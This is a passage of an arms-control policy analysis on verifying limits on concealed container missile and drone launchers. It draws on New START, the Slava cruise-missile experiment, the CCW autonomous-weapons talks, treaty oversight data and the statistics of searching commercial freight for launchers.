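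New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept the data exchanges, notices and inspections, but the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes its verification as less costly and complex than START I's. American inspectors left the Votkinsk gate when START I expired in December 2009, and the new treaty did not bring them back. New Paradigms Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* argued that the treaty's definition of a mobile launcher left out an empty missile train. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it recorded its own understanding that the limits would cover any new rail-mobile missiles. Russia did not deploy any, so the two countries never had to settle the point.

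### Cruise missiles at sea

None of these methods worked for sea-launched cruise missiles. In the 1980s the American Tomahawk, which is about six metres long, had nuclear and conventional versions that looked alike and fitted the same launchers, so even a perfect count of missiles would not have shown how many were nuclear. The missiles went to sea on ordinary warships and attack submarines that were also used for many other tasks. There was no equivalent of a rail garrison, and the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships.

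The Soviet Union wanted limits on sea-launched cruise missiles from early on. An American paper on the draft SALT II text of November 1975, held by the Ford Library, proposes deleting a ban on them that the Soviet side wanted. The protocol the two sides later signed with SALT II would have barred them from deploying cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres at sea or on land. It would have lasted only until the end of 1981 and allowed most flight tests to continue, but it never took legal effect.

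In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, near Yalta, to try to show that inspection was possible. The Soviet navy had put a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of the ship's launch tubes. The Americans placed a germanium detector, which measures the energy of gamma rays, directly on the tube. Steve Fetter and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1990 that the detector had identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimated that it could probably have done so from four metres away. A Soviet team detected the warhead's neutrons from a helicopter some tens of metres away.

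The experiment countered the claim that verification was technically impossible by showing that an inspector could confirm a nuclear warhead in a known launch tube without learning much about its design. However, the scientists did not have to search a fleet or deal with a navy trying to shield the warhead. The detection distances also meant that inspectors would have had to come aboard or fly very close, which was what the US Navy objected to.

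The United States and the Soviet Union settled for political declarations outside START I. Each would announce every year how many long-range nuclear cruise missiles it planned to have at sea, up to a ceiling of 880, and neither could inspect the other's ships. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would remove all these missiles from their ships. This removed more weapons than the ceiling would have, but again without inspections.

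This failure is a better guide to concealed launchers than the success with mobile missiles, because a drone or missile in a freight container is also small, travels on a platform with other uses, and may look identical to something the treaty allows. It is harder to find in one respect, because a conventional warhead contains no uranium or plutonium. The detectors used on the *Slava* would have measured only natural background radiation around a truck full of armed quadcopters.

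### Whether New START made Russia park its bombers outside

Within days of Operation Spiderweb, some commentators blamed an arms control treaty for the losses. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) stated that the treaty obliged Russia to keep its bombers in the open, where satellites could see them. If that were true, states would have good reason to refuse similar checks on other weapons.

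New START contained no such obligation. Article X banned concealment that impeded satellite verification but expressly allowed "environmental shelters", as START I had. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Podvig said that these include hangars, and that a country had to display a bomber in the open only when it wanted the other side to accept that it had eliminated the aircraft. The treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) is dated 8 April 2010. Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden extended the treaty in January 2021, which the bne IntelliNews article wrongly gives as the date they signed it.

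The claim may come from START I, which let each side ask the other to display its bombers but expired more than 15 years before the drone attack. The owner had 12 hours to bring the aircraft out, and the display ended 18 hours after the request. Each side could ordinarily choose the same air base no more than twice a year, though it could make extra requests after certain exercises and dispersals. Two ordinary displays come to at most 36 hours a year, or about 0.4 per cent of the time.

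The types of aircraft hit also count against the claim. Four of the 12 bombers in Weaver's tally were Tu-22M3s. START I lists the Tu-95 and Tu-160 as the existing Soviet heavy bombers, and New START did not count the Tu-22M3 as one either. Russia had also suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and was no longer sharing data or accepting inspections, so it is unlikely to have left bombers outside because of the treaty, which did not require it to do so.

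The EurAsian Times' *"Sitting Ducks" For Ukraine!* argues more carefully that parking in the open became usual practice under treaties that relied on satellites, although their text did not require it. It quotes a Wall Street Journal report that both Russia and the United States often leave bombers outside, partly for operational reasons and partly because of treaty obligations. Habit may have played a part, but a shortage of suitable bases more simply explains why so many aircraft were at the bases that Ukraine attacked. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that only about a quarter of Russia's roughly 100 military airfields have the 3,000-metre runway that a Tu-95MS or Tu-160 needs, and that only four suited permanent basing. After a strike on a missile warehouse in March 2025, commanders moved some of the bombers to Belaya and Olenya. Hangars for aircraft with 50-metre wingspans are also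 expensive, and Russia had not expected small drones in Siberia.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had entered into force 15 years earlier for a ten-year term, with one possible extension of five years, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that no long-term replacement was ready. Since then, no treaty has limited the number of American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons or required the two countries to exchange lists of them and accept inspections. New START's ban on concealment, which had always allowed both countries to keep bombers in hangars, has also lapsed. The 1988 and 1989 agreements on notice of ballistic missile launches and major bomber exercises were separate from New START and did not end with it.

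### The conditions that made counting possible

The mobile missiles that the treaties counted successfully came from few factories, were too large to hide in ordinary vehicles and needed special bases. The INF Treaty was easier still to verify because it banned a whole class of missiles. The table compares the mobile missiles with a container launcher built by an arms company and with small drones packed into an ordinary freight container.

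| Condition | Soviet mobile missile | Factory-built container launcher | Small drones in a commercial container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few factories | Met: inspectors could watch an assembly plant's gate | Partly met: few makers, but many firms could build the container | Not met: a garage is enough for assembly |
| Large items | Met: most vehicles were too small to hold one | Partly met: large, but the same size as freight | Not met: the drones fit in a van |
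| Special bases | Met: declared shelters and rail garrisons | Partly met: only if the owner keeps it at a base | Not met: a truck can park anywhere |
| Ban on the whole class | Met under INF, not under START I | Possible, if states would give up defensive launchers too | Not met: the same drones have many civilian uses |

Small drones in a commercial container meet none of the four conditions. A ban is the only one that governments could create by treaty, and it would help little on its own, because a container of quadcopters might belong to a company that stages light shows. Under the INF Treaty, any SS-20 found after the deadline was proof of cheating, because nobody had an innocent reason to own one.

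A factory-built launcher is closer to the mobile missiles that earlier treaties counted. An army that buys several dozen will usually store them, train crews on them and send them back to the maker for repairs, and inspectors could count them at the sites where this happens. But the SS-24 had to return to its garrison, whereas the trucks in Operation Spiderweb made one journey and then blew up.

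## Choosing a limit that can be checked

No treaty in force specifically limits container launchers or autonomous weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, asked an expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The legal news site Jurist reports that states will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. Anyone drafting a limit therefore still has to choose whether it applies to the launcher, the munition, the software, the disguise or the attack.

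### What the CCW conference decided

Many governments had hoped for a treaty. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of the responsible committee, proposed that states finish a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol in 2027.

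The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. Løvold's newsletter article *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how this weakened the proposal. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. By the last night, the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included a call for states to "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries, although the objections reported from those last hours are Russia's.

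The treaty's supporters argue that governments wrote the laws of war for people making targeting decisions, not for software. Austria added that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters. Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, a weaker commitment.

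Russia and the United States set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He thought each state should decide for itself how people control them. The American delegate wanted several more years of expert work on how existing rules apply, possibly in legal and technical subgroups. According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms at the November conference.

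Russia is right that existing law already covers these weapons, but that law gives outsiders no right to inspect them before their owners use them. The supporters' treaty might not have given outsiders that right either, because the draft they wanted to build on had no provision for inspections.

### How the CCW draft would apply to a waiting launcher

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator carrying out those steps. This would include a container of drones that search for their own targets, but not Club-K with missiles aimed at fixed coordinates or a truck of piloted quadcopters. The draft addresses how a weapon chooses its target but does not address disguise.

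Two sub-paragraphs close gaps in the characterization. A weapon still counts if an operator tells the drones to attack "any large bomber", because setting a target's parameters does not exclude the weapon. A weapon that only destroys objects also counts. This matters for attacks on parked aircraft, because the word "lethal" could otherwise be read to exclude them. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted on keeping that word.

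In September 2026 the group's chair explained, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as one formation that the attackers have identified, from a category within which the system picks the targets. That distinction helps with the earlier example of the scattered tanks, because drones sent after that formation would apparently remain outside the characterization, while drones sent after any tank in the area would fall inside it. But judging systems by capability makes inspection harder, because a weapon that its owner always uses with pilots would still be covered if the software could operate without them.

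For weapons inside the characterization, the December draft recommends limits that read quite differently when the weapon waits before it attacks.

**Duration.** The draft would restrict how long a weapon operates but doesn't specify when the clock starts. Suppose the limit is 24 hours, and a container waits for 30 days after a person last checked the target, then launches drones that fly for 70 minutes. The owner has complied if the clock starts at launch, but broke the limit on the second day if it starts at the check. A drafter who wants to restrain waiting launchers should start the clock at the last human check.

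The draft calls for both a limit on geographical scope and a "defined perimeter". A drone with a range of 100 kilometres can reach about 31,400 square kilometres around its launcher. If the perimeter is a circle with a five-kilometre radius around an airfield, the drone may attack only within about 79 square kilometres. The perimeter should be drawn around the target, because one drawn around the launch truck would move with it.

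Limiting each weapon to one engagement would not restrict one-way attack drones, because each can strike only once anyway. Rheinmetall's two containers would still allow 18 and 126 strikes respectively. A limit on the number of engagements has to apply to the whole container, or to everything launched on one order.

**Deactivation.** States should ensure that someone can switch the weapon off in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a launcher with no communications link could comply by using a timer. A timer is better than nothing, but a commander who learns on the second day that aid workers have moved into the target could not use it to stop an attack on the third day.

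The draft says that states "should" do all of these things. It also asks them to conduct legal reviews of their own weapons and says that they "must" have internal means of investigating possible violations. It gives no role to foreign inspectors, requires no declarations and creates no body to receive complaints.

Later versions changed some of this. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revision from June 2026, a draft final report from July and the final report the group adopted on 4 September. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty said the draft then under discussion still had limits on time, space, type of target and number of engagements, along with deactivation and a rule that only a human could change the mission's parameters.

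Some of that wording was dropped during the week. France told the preparatory meeting that the final report lacked limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human judgement and control, though Italy said the report still had measures to put those ideas into practice. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) adds that American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed human review of targets selected by AI. These accounts don't establish whether the limits on time and area were kept, so a drafter should quote those limits only from the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and treat the December wording as a proposal.

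The only evidence that the final report covers verification is one phrase in the transcript, where France lists "verification measures" among the contents. This may be an error of interpretation or transcription, because the chair did not mention verification and the chair's summary lists regulations at about the same point. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

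### Five possible limits

A separate agreement on concealed launchers could limit any of five things. The table's last column is a judgement based on what states have built, used or said in the CCW, because nobody has put these exact proposals to them.

| Limit on | What an inspector would look for | What could stay hidden | Who would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container launchers | Opening roofs, launch cells and firing electronics at declared bases | Launchers in private workshops; pallets and wooden cabins outside the definition | The United States, Russia, China and Iran; Germany, Norway and South Korea as makers |
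| Munitions by range or payload | Length, diameter, weight and flight tests | True range; any number of drones below the threshold | The same states, and Ukraine |
| Autonomous target selection | Radio links and onboard computers | The software and later changes to it | Russia and the United States; Türkiye, if it meant showing source code |
| Disguise as civilian freight | A loaded launcher in commercial traffic or without agreed markings | An unmarked launcher, until someone opens the container | Ukraine and Israel; the United States, for designs that rely on disguise |
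| Use only | Wreckage, orders and mission records after an attack | All preparations before the launch | Fewest states, though Russia sees no need for new rules |

A limit on container launchers is the closest to the old missile treaties and the easiest to check at a military base. Suppose a party keeps 200 containers at a base, five of which are undeclared launchers. Inspectors who open 20 at random have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one launcher. After four such visits the chance is 88 per cent, if the launchers stay on the base and inspectors draw a new sample each time. The agreement would have to forbid the party from moving containers off the base once inspectors announce a visit.

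The weak point of such a limit is its definition of a launcher. A limit on launchers in standard-size containers would cover air-defence launchers such as GRIZZLY but miss Hanwha's pallet and the wooden cabins used in Operation Spiderweb. Extending it to any box that can release drones would also cover equipment used by light-show companies. Exempting air-defence launchers would make the limit more acceptable to armies, but inspectors would then have to determine what each launcher could fire, because a Hellfire can also hit ground targets.

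**Range or payload.** A ban on container-launched munitions with a range above 150 kilometres or a warhead above 50 kilograms would cover the Naval Strike Missile, ATACMS and the smaller Club-K missile, which has a range of only 130 kilometres but a 145-kilogram warhead. It would still allow Rheinmetall's FV-014 and every quadcopter used in Spiderweb. Thresholds low enough to cover those drones would also cover much of the equipment that infantry units now carry.

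Inspectors can weigh a warhead if the owner lets them, but range is harder to check because it depends on fuel, speed and altitude, as the dispute over Russia's 9M729 showed. A payload limit is most useful for keeping large missiles off merchant ships. It is less useful when the target is a parked bomber, which a small charge in the right place can destroy.

**Autonomous target selection** is what the CCW is discussing, and it is the hardest of the five to check before an attack, because the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. A drafter could require every munition to have a working communications link and a record of who approved the target, which would at least give an investigator something to ask for later. An army that expects heavy jamming would object to the link, because it wanted autonomy to cope with jamming.

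Inspectors could verify a rule against disguised launchers without counting launchers or examining software. Each party would give its launchers an agreed visible feature, or promise to keep loaded launchers out of commercial traffic, civilian ports and merchant ships. Finding one container that broke the rule would prove a violation, much as finding one SS-20 would have after the INF Treaty's deadline. The rule would have covered Spiderweb whether or not the drones selected their own targets.

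Today an army caught with missiles in a plain container on a public road can call this routine transport, and existing law often supports it. The limit would remove that explanation, but it would not make an unmarked launcher any easier to find among ordinary freight.

Armies have a serious objection to markings, which would show an attacker exactly which containers to hit. A rule limited to commercial traffic largely meets this objection. An army could still mix launchers with identical empty containers on its own bases, where the confusion would not endanger merchant crews or lorry drivers, but it could not send the launchers out among commercial freight.

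A use-only limit would allow every kind of launcher but forbid certain attacks, such as those from merchant ships or by weapons whose targets nobody has checked for a day. Such rules are the easiest to agree on because nobody has to give up equipment or admit inspectors, and they resemble what the CCW already covers. But they provide no warning. Investigators start work after the attack, often with damaged evidence, and an owner planning a surprise attack may already have accepted the consequences of being blamed.

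The best of these options seems to be a ban on loaded launchers in commercial traffic, combined with declarations of factory-built container launchers at military bases. Inspectors could check the bases, and a loaded launcher found on a road or ship would be easy to recognize as a violation. Limits on autonomy could follow as rules on use, with a duty to keep mission records. These measures would not stop a security service willing to break the agreement with home-made cabins and small drones. Drafters should say so openly, because governments that expect the agreement to prevent another attack like Spiderweb will call it a failure after the first violation.

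### Whether restraint is worth having

Some governments may reasonably doubt that any such limit is in their interest. The best argument for hidden launchers is that they can survive a first strike. A state that keeps all its missiles in a few known places has a reason to fire early in a crisis, because an enemy might destroy them in the first hour. If most of its launchers would survive, as in the earlier example of ten hidden among 190 ordinary containers, it can wait for better information. Its enemy also gains less by attacking first. Nuclear powers have long made the same argument for submarines and mobile missiles, and many arms control specialists accept it.

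A ban on disguise could also be unfair. Spiderweb destroyed bombers of the kinds Russia used to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine from far beyond the range of most Ukrainian weapons. A ban would have protected those bombers without restricting Russia's missiles. Such a rule would have little effect on governments with large air forces but might deprive weaker ones of their only way of hitting back.

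The case against concealed launchers begins with their location. A launcher on its owner's territory can wait out a crisis, but one parked beside an enemy's airfield is mainly useful for striking first, and its owner has to worry about losing it. Suppose a state has five launchers inside an enemy country, and each has a 2 per cent chance of discovery every day. The chance that the enemy finds at least one is about 51 per cent after a week and 95 per cent after 30 days. After the first discovery, the owner must expect a search for the rest and may decide to fire while it still can. The enemy does not know whether there are four more or 40, and may attack the owner's command posts because it cannot find the others.

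Nuclear forces make this more dangerous. By Weaver's figures, Spiderweb destroyed or damaged about 12 per cent of Russia's two main bomber fleets with conventional explosives. Russia could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack with its land-based missiles and submarines, and it did not respond to Spiderweb with nuclear weapons. During a confrontation between Russia and the United States, the same attack could look like the start of an attempt to disarm one side. Drone strikes on early-warning radars or command links would be even more dangerous, because the victim would know less about what was happening. An observer who sees a missile launched from a container also cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear.

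At sea, as Clarke warned, the danger also falls on merchant crews, who cannot quickly prove that their containers hold only civilian cargo.

The case for hiding launchers is strongest for those on an army's own bases and weakest for those in commercial traffic or near nuclear forces, so even a government that values surprise has reason to pursue partial restraint. This does not fully answer Ukraine's objection, because a country already under attack has little reason to care about a future crisis between other powers. It would probably want the agreement to apply only in peacetime or to come with limits on the bombers' missiles. A rule would add the most in peacetime anyway, because much of the law on wartime deception does not apply then.

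### Oversight in 128 arms control agreements

If states did agree on a limit, the historical record suggests that they might well leave out any means of checking it. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each provided. They used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden and four categories:

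1. Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
2. Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
3. Consultation: states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
4. No oversight at all.

The largest category, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements (about 50), had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

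The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so its categories deserve some caution. One heading wrongly presents the 40 per cent as a share of all regulated weapons, when the data count an agreement on one obscure device the same as one that covers thousands of missiles. The drop after the 1990s would also mean less if states made fewer agreements of every kind, and the published summary gives no totals by decade. The work still shows that states often agree to limits with no way of checking them. By its categories, the December CCW draft would be another such agreement, since it offers only national reviews and voluntary exchanges.

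Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of a political condition in which both sides trusted each other and felt highly vulnerable. Counting treaties cannot establish that, and the INF Treaty fits it only partly, since distrust between the two sides is why its inspections were so detailed. They also say that rivals accept inspections when undetected cheating could ruin them and they have no other way to detect it, which seems to fit better. Concealed launchers may be becoming that serious a threat for countries with exposed bomber bases, but most other governments have not yet lost anything to one.

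They recommend leaving the CCW if talks there stay blocked. In 2007, states frustrated by its consensus rule began the Oslo Process, separate talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Participants agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since. Løvold also expects supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to negotiate outside the CCW.

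A treaty negotiated like the Oslo Process would produce rules on concealed launchers quickly, but among the states least likely to build them. Norway, where that process began, now has a container launcher to sell, and a government that joined could still require its manufacturers to mark launchers visibly and record every one they export. Port states could refuse entry to merchant ships carrying loaded launchers. The main owners would have no obligations, and nobody could inspect their bases.

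### Steps that need no treaty

Governments that cannot agree on a limit can still make accidents and false alarms less likely through what diplomats call confidence-building measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists examples from the Cold War and after: crisis hotlines, observers at military exercises, reports of arms transfers, and rules for warships that meet at sea. The paper's proposals concern large AI models, but the older military examples are easy to apply to launchers. Such measures are usually voluntary, need few participants and can begin small, but states can also abandon them more easily than treaties.

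Advance notice of tests and movements would be an easy first step. The United States published photographs of sailors loading a containerized launcher for an exercise in Norway, and Kongsberg announced its test firing, so notice of similar events would reveal little more. If analysts see 12 movements of suspected container launchers in a year and the owner had announced ten of them, they can concentrate on the other two. An owner could hide a real deployment among announced exercises, so analysts would also need to check that the launchers returned afterwards.

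A state could also declare publicly that it will not put loaded launchers on merchant ships or in commercial freight. Bush and Gorbachev removed nuclear cruise missiles from their countries' ships after separate announcements in 1991, without a treaty or inspections. An honest state would have to change little to comply if it already keeps its launchers with military units. A state could easily break the declaration in secret, but finding missiles aboard one of its merchant ships would show that it had done so.

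Nuclear powers have a particular interest in promising not to place hidden launchers near each other's bomber bases, missile fields and early-warning radars. A crisis line would support that promise. If guards found a truck of drones near a bomber base, their government could ask its rival at once whether it had sent them. The rival would deny it whether or not it was guilty, so the call would be most useful if it led to an offer that could be checked, such as help tracing the serial numbers of the drones or their communications equipment.

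The least controversial measure is for countries to tell each other how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. The American delegate called such voluntary exchanges a confidence-building measure in their own right, and India wanted the CCW group to become a place for them. Governments could publish the longest time that a launcher may wait after a person last checked its target, who may extend that time, and what the weapon does if it loses contact. General statements that people remain in control would add nothing. Russia thinks each state should choose its own form of control, but it could still tell others what it has chosen.

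## Searching commercial traffic for undeclared launchers

Under a ban on loaded launchers in commercial traffic, finding one would prove a violation. But if there were only a few, random checks at current customs inspection rates would probably miss them. Scanning every container could produce about a thousand false alarms for each launcher detected. Past seizures of hidden arms suggest that searches work when information has already narrowed them to a particular ship, sender or place.

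### Container traffic and how much of it officers check

UNCTAD, the UN's trade body, forecasts in *Global maritime trade set to stall in 2026 amid shipping disruptions* (2026) that sea trade will stagnate this year. Citing the same review, Feng (2026) reports in *2026年全球海上贸易可能零增长* ("Global sea trade may see zero growth in 2026") that ships carried 12.3 billion tonnes of cargo in 2025 and that container trade should still grow by 3.3 per cent in 2026.

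The number of containers is less certain. Freight News' *Container volumes break through TEU milestone* reports an industry estimate of more than a billion 20-foot units in 2025. This appears to be a total of port handling, which counts a container again at every port that handles it. A 40-foot container counts as two units each time. If every container were 40 feet long and went directly from one port to another, a billion units would amount to 250 million journeys.

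US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) processed 88,582 truck, rail and sea containers on a typical day in fiscal year 2024, or about 32 million over the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tariffs, smuggling, and the US-Mexico border wall*.

CBP has long said that it reviews information on all arriving cargo, but it scans much less. In fiscal year 2024 it scanned about 98 per cent of rail cars, 15 per cent of arriving commercial trucks, 2 per cent of sea containers and 1 per cent of passenger vehicles (Congressional Research Service, *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows*, 2025). *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino, 2026), a senior CBP official's testimony to Congress, reports more than 17 million scans in fiscal year 2025. That total combines cars with freight, so it does not show whether the share of sea containers scanned has changed. CBP also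 aimed to scan 70 per cent of commercial vehicles at the south-western land crossings by the end of September 2026. In June, Senator Hassan's office was still asking the agency what percentage it scanned.

Figures for the containers that officers open are older and less clear. FreightWaves' *CBP says it reviews data on all incoming containers* reports a statement from George W. Bush's presidency in which the agency said it had physically inspected 6 per cent. The statement describes inspection with X-ray and radiation equipment, so that figure may include containers that nobody opened. FreightWaves' *CSI's evolution* reports 104,000 examinations at foreign ports in fiscal year 2013, just under one for every 100 of the 11.2 million shipping documents reviewed. Officers often open a container only after a scan has given them reason to, so they probably open a smaller share today than they scan.

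### What documents, scans and physical searches can show

Screening starts before a container leaves for the United States, according to *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Importers and carriers send cargo data at least 24 hours before loading. The carrier later sends a plan showing where each container sits on the ship, and the ship has to list its last five foreign ports 96 hours before it arrives. Analysts and software compare this information with intelligence reports.

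These documents can reveal a shipment that makes no commercial sense or a container missing from the cargo list. Coast Guard staff at the national targeting centre told GAO that they often find unlisted containers. But the documents contain only what somebody chose to declare, and a false description can be consistent.

X-ray or gamma-ray images let an officer check cargo against the declared goods without relying on the sender's word. A large launcher would look very different from a load of furniture. The image may still leave doubt about what an object is for, because plenty of lawful cargo consists of tubes, frames, motors and batteries. Radiation detectors do not help find conventional warheads.

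Opening a container usually reveals what is inside, but it can be slow and expensive. The Journal of Commerce (2026) describes an inspection of one container belonging to Saverglass, a glass importer. The inspection took 17 days and held up nine other containers on the same shipping document. Saverglass was billed nearly $45,000 to release all ten and is disputing the charge.

### The law that requires scanning of every container

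In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring every US-bound sea container to be scanned with imaging and radiation equipment before it leaves a foreign port. The original deadline was July 2012, but the law lets the Department of Homeland Security postpone the requirement, and the department has done so repeatedly.

One reason is the cost of scanning every U.S.-bound container overseas, which the Congressional Budget Office put at $12–32 billion over a decade, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Estimates Costs Of 100 Percent Overseas Container Scanning*. At 10 million containers a year, that would be $120 to $320 per container. Foreign governments could also respond by requiring the United States to scan everything it exports to them.

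The scans would also have to take place in ports that the United States does not run. As of September 2024, 61 foreign ports took part in its Container Security Initiative, under which American officers ask local officials to scan or open suspicious containers. Local governments can decline, and FreightWaves reported that they refused about 6 per cent of requests. Those requests covered only containers that American officers had already singled out, so scanning every container would require much more from the same governments.

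Finally, somebody has to interpret the images. Defense Daily's *Technology Still Lacking To Automatically Find Threats In Shipping Containers* reports that a CBP official told members of the House that no available technology could detect threats in containers automatically and that relying on people would slow trade. CBP has been developing software to pick out unusual images for officers to check first, but the Congressional Research Service found that it had not put this software into use by September 2025. By the end of 2024, CBP had also installed only 50 of the 150 fixed scanning systems it bought for its border crossings with money from 2019, and 43 were still in storage.

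### The chance of finding a launcher at random

Suppose inspectors open a random fraction f of all containers, and k of the containers hold launchers. Each of those k containers goes unopened with probability 1 − f, and all of them go unopened with probability about (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one launcher is therefore about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If ten containers hold launchers and inspectors open 1 per cent of all containers at random, the chance of finding at least one launcher is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they would have to open about 26 per cent, or 260,000 containers in a year's traffic of a million.

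This calculation suits a treaty inspector, who needs to find only one launcher to prove a violation. A border officer needs to stop all ten, and opening 26 per cent of the containers gives a chance of less than one in 700,000 of doing that. For a 95 per cent chance, the officer would have to open 99.5 per cent of them.

Finding no launchers is weak evidence that there are none. Inspectors who open 10,000 of a million containers at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one launcher only if about 300 or more of the containers hold one. If they find none, there could still be about 300.

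Even a low rate of checking can worry an owner. Kyiv Post pointed out that an army loses effective control of a weapon once it sends the container off, and that customs checks are likely to increase when tension rises. If each of ten containers has a 2 per cent chance of discovery, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one gives the operation away. A government planning a surprise attack might accept that risk, but one that stored launchers abroad for years would face it again each time it moved them.

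### False alarms

Scanning a container is quicker than opening it, but inspectors who scan everything and open only what looks suspicious could still open thousands of harmless containers. Suppose there are again ten launchers among a million containers, and a scanner flags 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other containers. On average, it will flag nine launchers and about 10,000 harmless containers, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real.

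If a crew needs half a day to unload and search a container, 10,000 false alarms will keep 20 crews busy for 250 working days. Even at a tenth of the cost Saverglass faced, the searches would cost importers $45 million. Officers would find drugs or other contraband in some of the flagged containers, but after opening a thousand harmless ones for every launcher, they may come to expect the next alarm to be false. A much better scanner that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of containers would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, or more than 100 for each launcher it found.

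The rates in this example are invented, and public evidence about real ones is thin. GAO reported in January 2025 that the Coast Guard and its partners had no measurable goals for judging whether their protection of ships and cargo worked. A year later, GAO found that CBP had not clearly defined or reported results for two of its three main measures of scanner performance, inspection rates and cargo examinations. CBP's 17 million scans in fiscal year 2025 helped it seize 110,000 pounds of drugs and find 66 hidden passengers, but nobody can calculate what share of contraband scanning catches without knowing how much got through.

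### How a tip changes the numbers

Now suppose an informant names a group of senders who shipped 2,000 of the million containers, and eight of the ten launchers are in those 2,000. The scanner works as before.

| | All traffic | After the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Containers to search | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Launchers among them | 10 | 8 |
| True alarms, on average | 9 | About 7 |
| False alarms, on average | About 10,000 | About 20 |
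| Containers to open at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one launcher | About 260,000 | About 625 |

About one alarm in four is now real. Inspectors could also skip the scanner and open all 2,000 containers, a fifth as many as in the 1 per cent random search. They would find eight launchers, whereas the random search had a 10 per cent chance of finding any.

The search now depends almost entirely on the informant. Two of the ten launchers are outside the group, and all ten may be if the informant is lying or mistaken. If the tip has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the search has close to a 50 per cent chance of success, however good the scanner is.

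CBP already works on this principle. Sabatino says that most of its large scanners examine vehicles or shipments that officers have chosen using shipping data, intelligence and a computer system that looks for high-risk cargo. The 2 per cent of sea containers that CBP scans are therefore far from a random sample, and its chance of finding a launcher depends mostly on how well it chooses them. Opening a few containers at random would still be worthwhile, because otherwise the agency would learn only about the kinds of shipment it already suspects.

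### What prompted past seizures

In July 2013, Panama stopped a North Korean cargo ship, the *Chong Chon Gang*, sailing from Cuba to the Panama Canal, because officials suspected it was carrying drugs. Beneath more than 200,000 bags of sugar, they found 25 containers and six trailers of military equipment, including two MiG-21 fighters, 15 aircraft engines and parts of air-defence missile systems. Cuba said the weapons were obsolete and were going to North Korea for repair. A UN panel of experts concluded that the shipment broke the sanctions on North Korea.

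Panama was right to suspect the ship, although it was wrong about what the ship was carrying, and its suspicion justified days of unloading. No realistic programme of random checks would have spent that long unloading sugar. The case is only a partial test of searching for concealed launchers, because the weapons were in pieces and nobody could have fired them from the ship.

Two recent seizures of cargo bound for the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, also reportedly followed surveillance. On 29 June 2026 the Giants Brigades, a Yemeni force that fights the Houthis, stopped a boat in the Bab al-Mandab strait carrying equipment for making drones and explosive boats. NewsYemen (2026) reports that the force had tracked the boat as it headed for the Houthi-held coast, and that it arrested three sailors. Two weeks later the same force caught another boat in the strait,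 carrying materials for making weapons. The force credited surveillance and intelligence, according to Alwahdawi Net (2026).

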